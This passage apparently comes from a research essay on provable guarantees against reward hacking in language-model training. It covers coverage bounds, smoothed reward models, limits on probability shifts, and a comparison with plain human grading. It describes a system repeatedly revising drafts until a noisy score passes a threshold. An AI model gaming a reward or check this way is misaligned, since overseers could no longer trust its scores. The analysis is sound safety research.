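The adaptive lemma could still be useful where something limits the changes. Suppose a system can revise a fixed draft over ten rounds, with one noisy score per round, until a score passes a threshold. A bad draft, scored ten times without changes, has a 1% chance of ever passing. If no revision moves further than 0.1σ from the original, the total budget is √10 × 0.1σ, or about 0.32σ, and the upper version of the same bound puts the chance of passing at no more than 2.2%. With revisions of up to σ, the chance could be as high as 80%. Over a million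 rounds, even revisions of 0.01σ add up to a budget of 10σ, which makes the bound almost 100% and therefore useless as a guarantee.

### The conditions for a useful theorem

A developer could combine the coverage bound with a limit on probabilities. Let p be the share of the reference policy's responses that lie further than ρ from any labeled response. If training makes no response more than k times as likely, such distant responses make up at most kp of the trained policy's output. Their errors can be as large as 1, while all other errors obey the coverage bound. The average error is therefore at most

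η + (L + L*)ρ + kp

With ρ = 0.1, p = 0.001, k = 10 and the other values as before, the average error is at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.16. If the trained policy has an average smoothed reward of 0.75, its responses deserve at least 0.59 on average. If the reference policy's responses deserve 0.5, this rules out reward hacking in the strict sense. The result depends on smoothing, because an unsmoothed reward model with a Lipschitz constant of 50 would make the bound larger than 5.

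Nobody has shown that a language reward model comes close to these values. To make such a theorem useful, researchers would have to meet several conditions:

- True quality must change slowly with distance. People could grade pairs of nearby responses to test this, but a policy might still find pairs that the test missed.
- The smoothed reward must be accurate on nearly all of the labeled responses, at a noise level high enough to keep L small.
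- The policy's responses must stay close to labeled ones. Developers can check this during training without knowing the true reward, by sampling the policy and measuring the distances. They then no longer need a limit on k, and they can collect new labels when the distances grow.
- The guaranteed error must be smaller than the improvement that training is supposed to bring. A limit of 0.16 is of little use late in training, when the policy's responses differ by a few hundredths.

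The theorem would also have to improve on a simple test. If people grade 1,000 random responses from a finished policy on a scale from 0 to 1, there is at least a 99.9% chance that the policy's true average grade is no more than 0.06 below the sample average. This test requires trustworthy graders, but no smoothing, measure of distance between texts, or assumption about the reward model. However, it covers only one policy, after training. Checking every step of a 2,000-step run this way would take two million grades, and people use reward models to avoid that much human grading.
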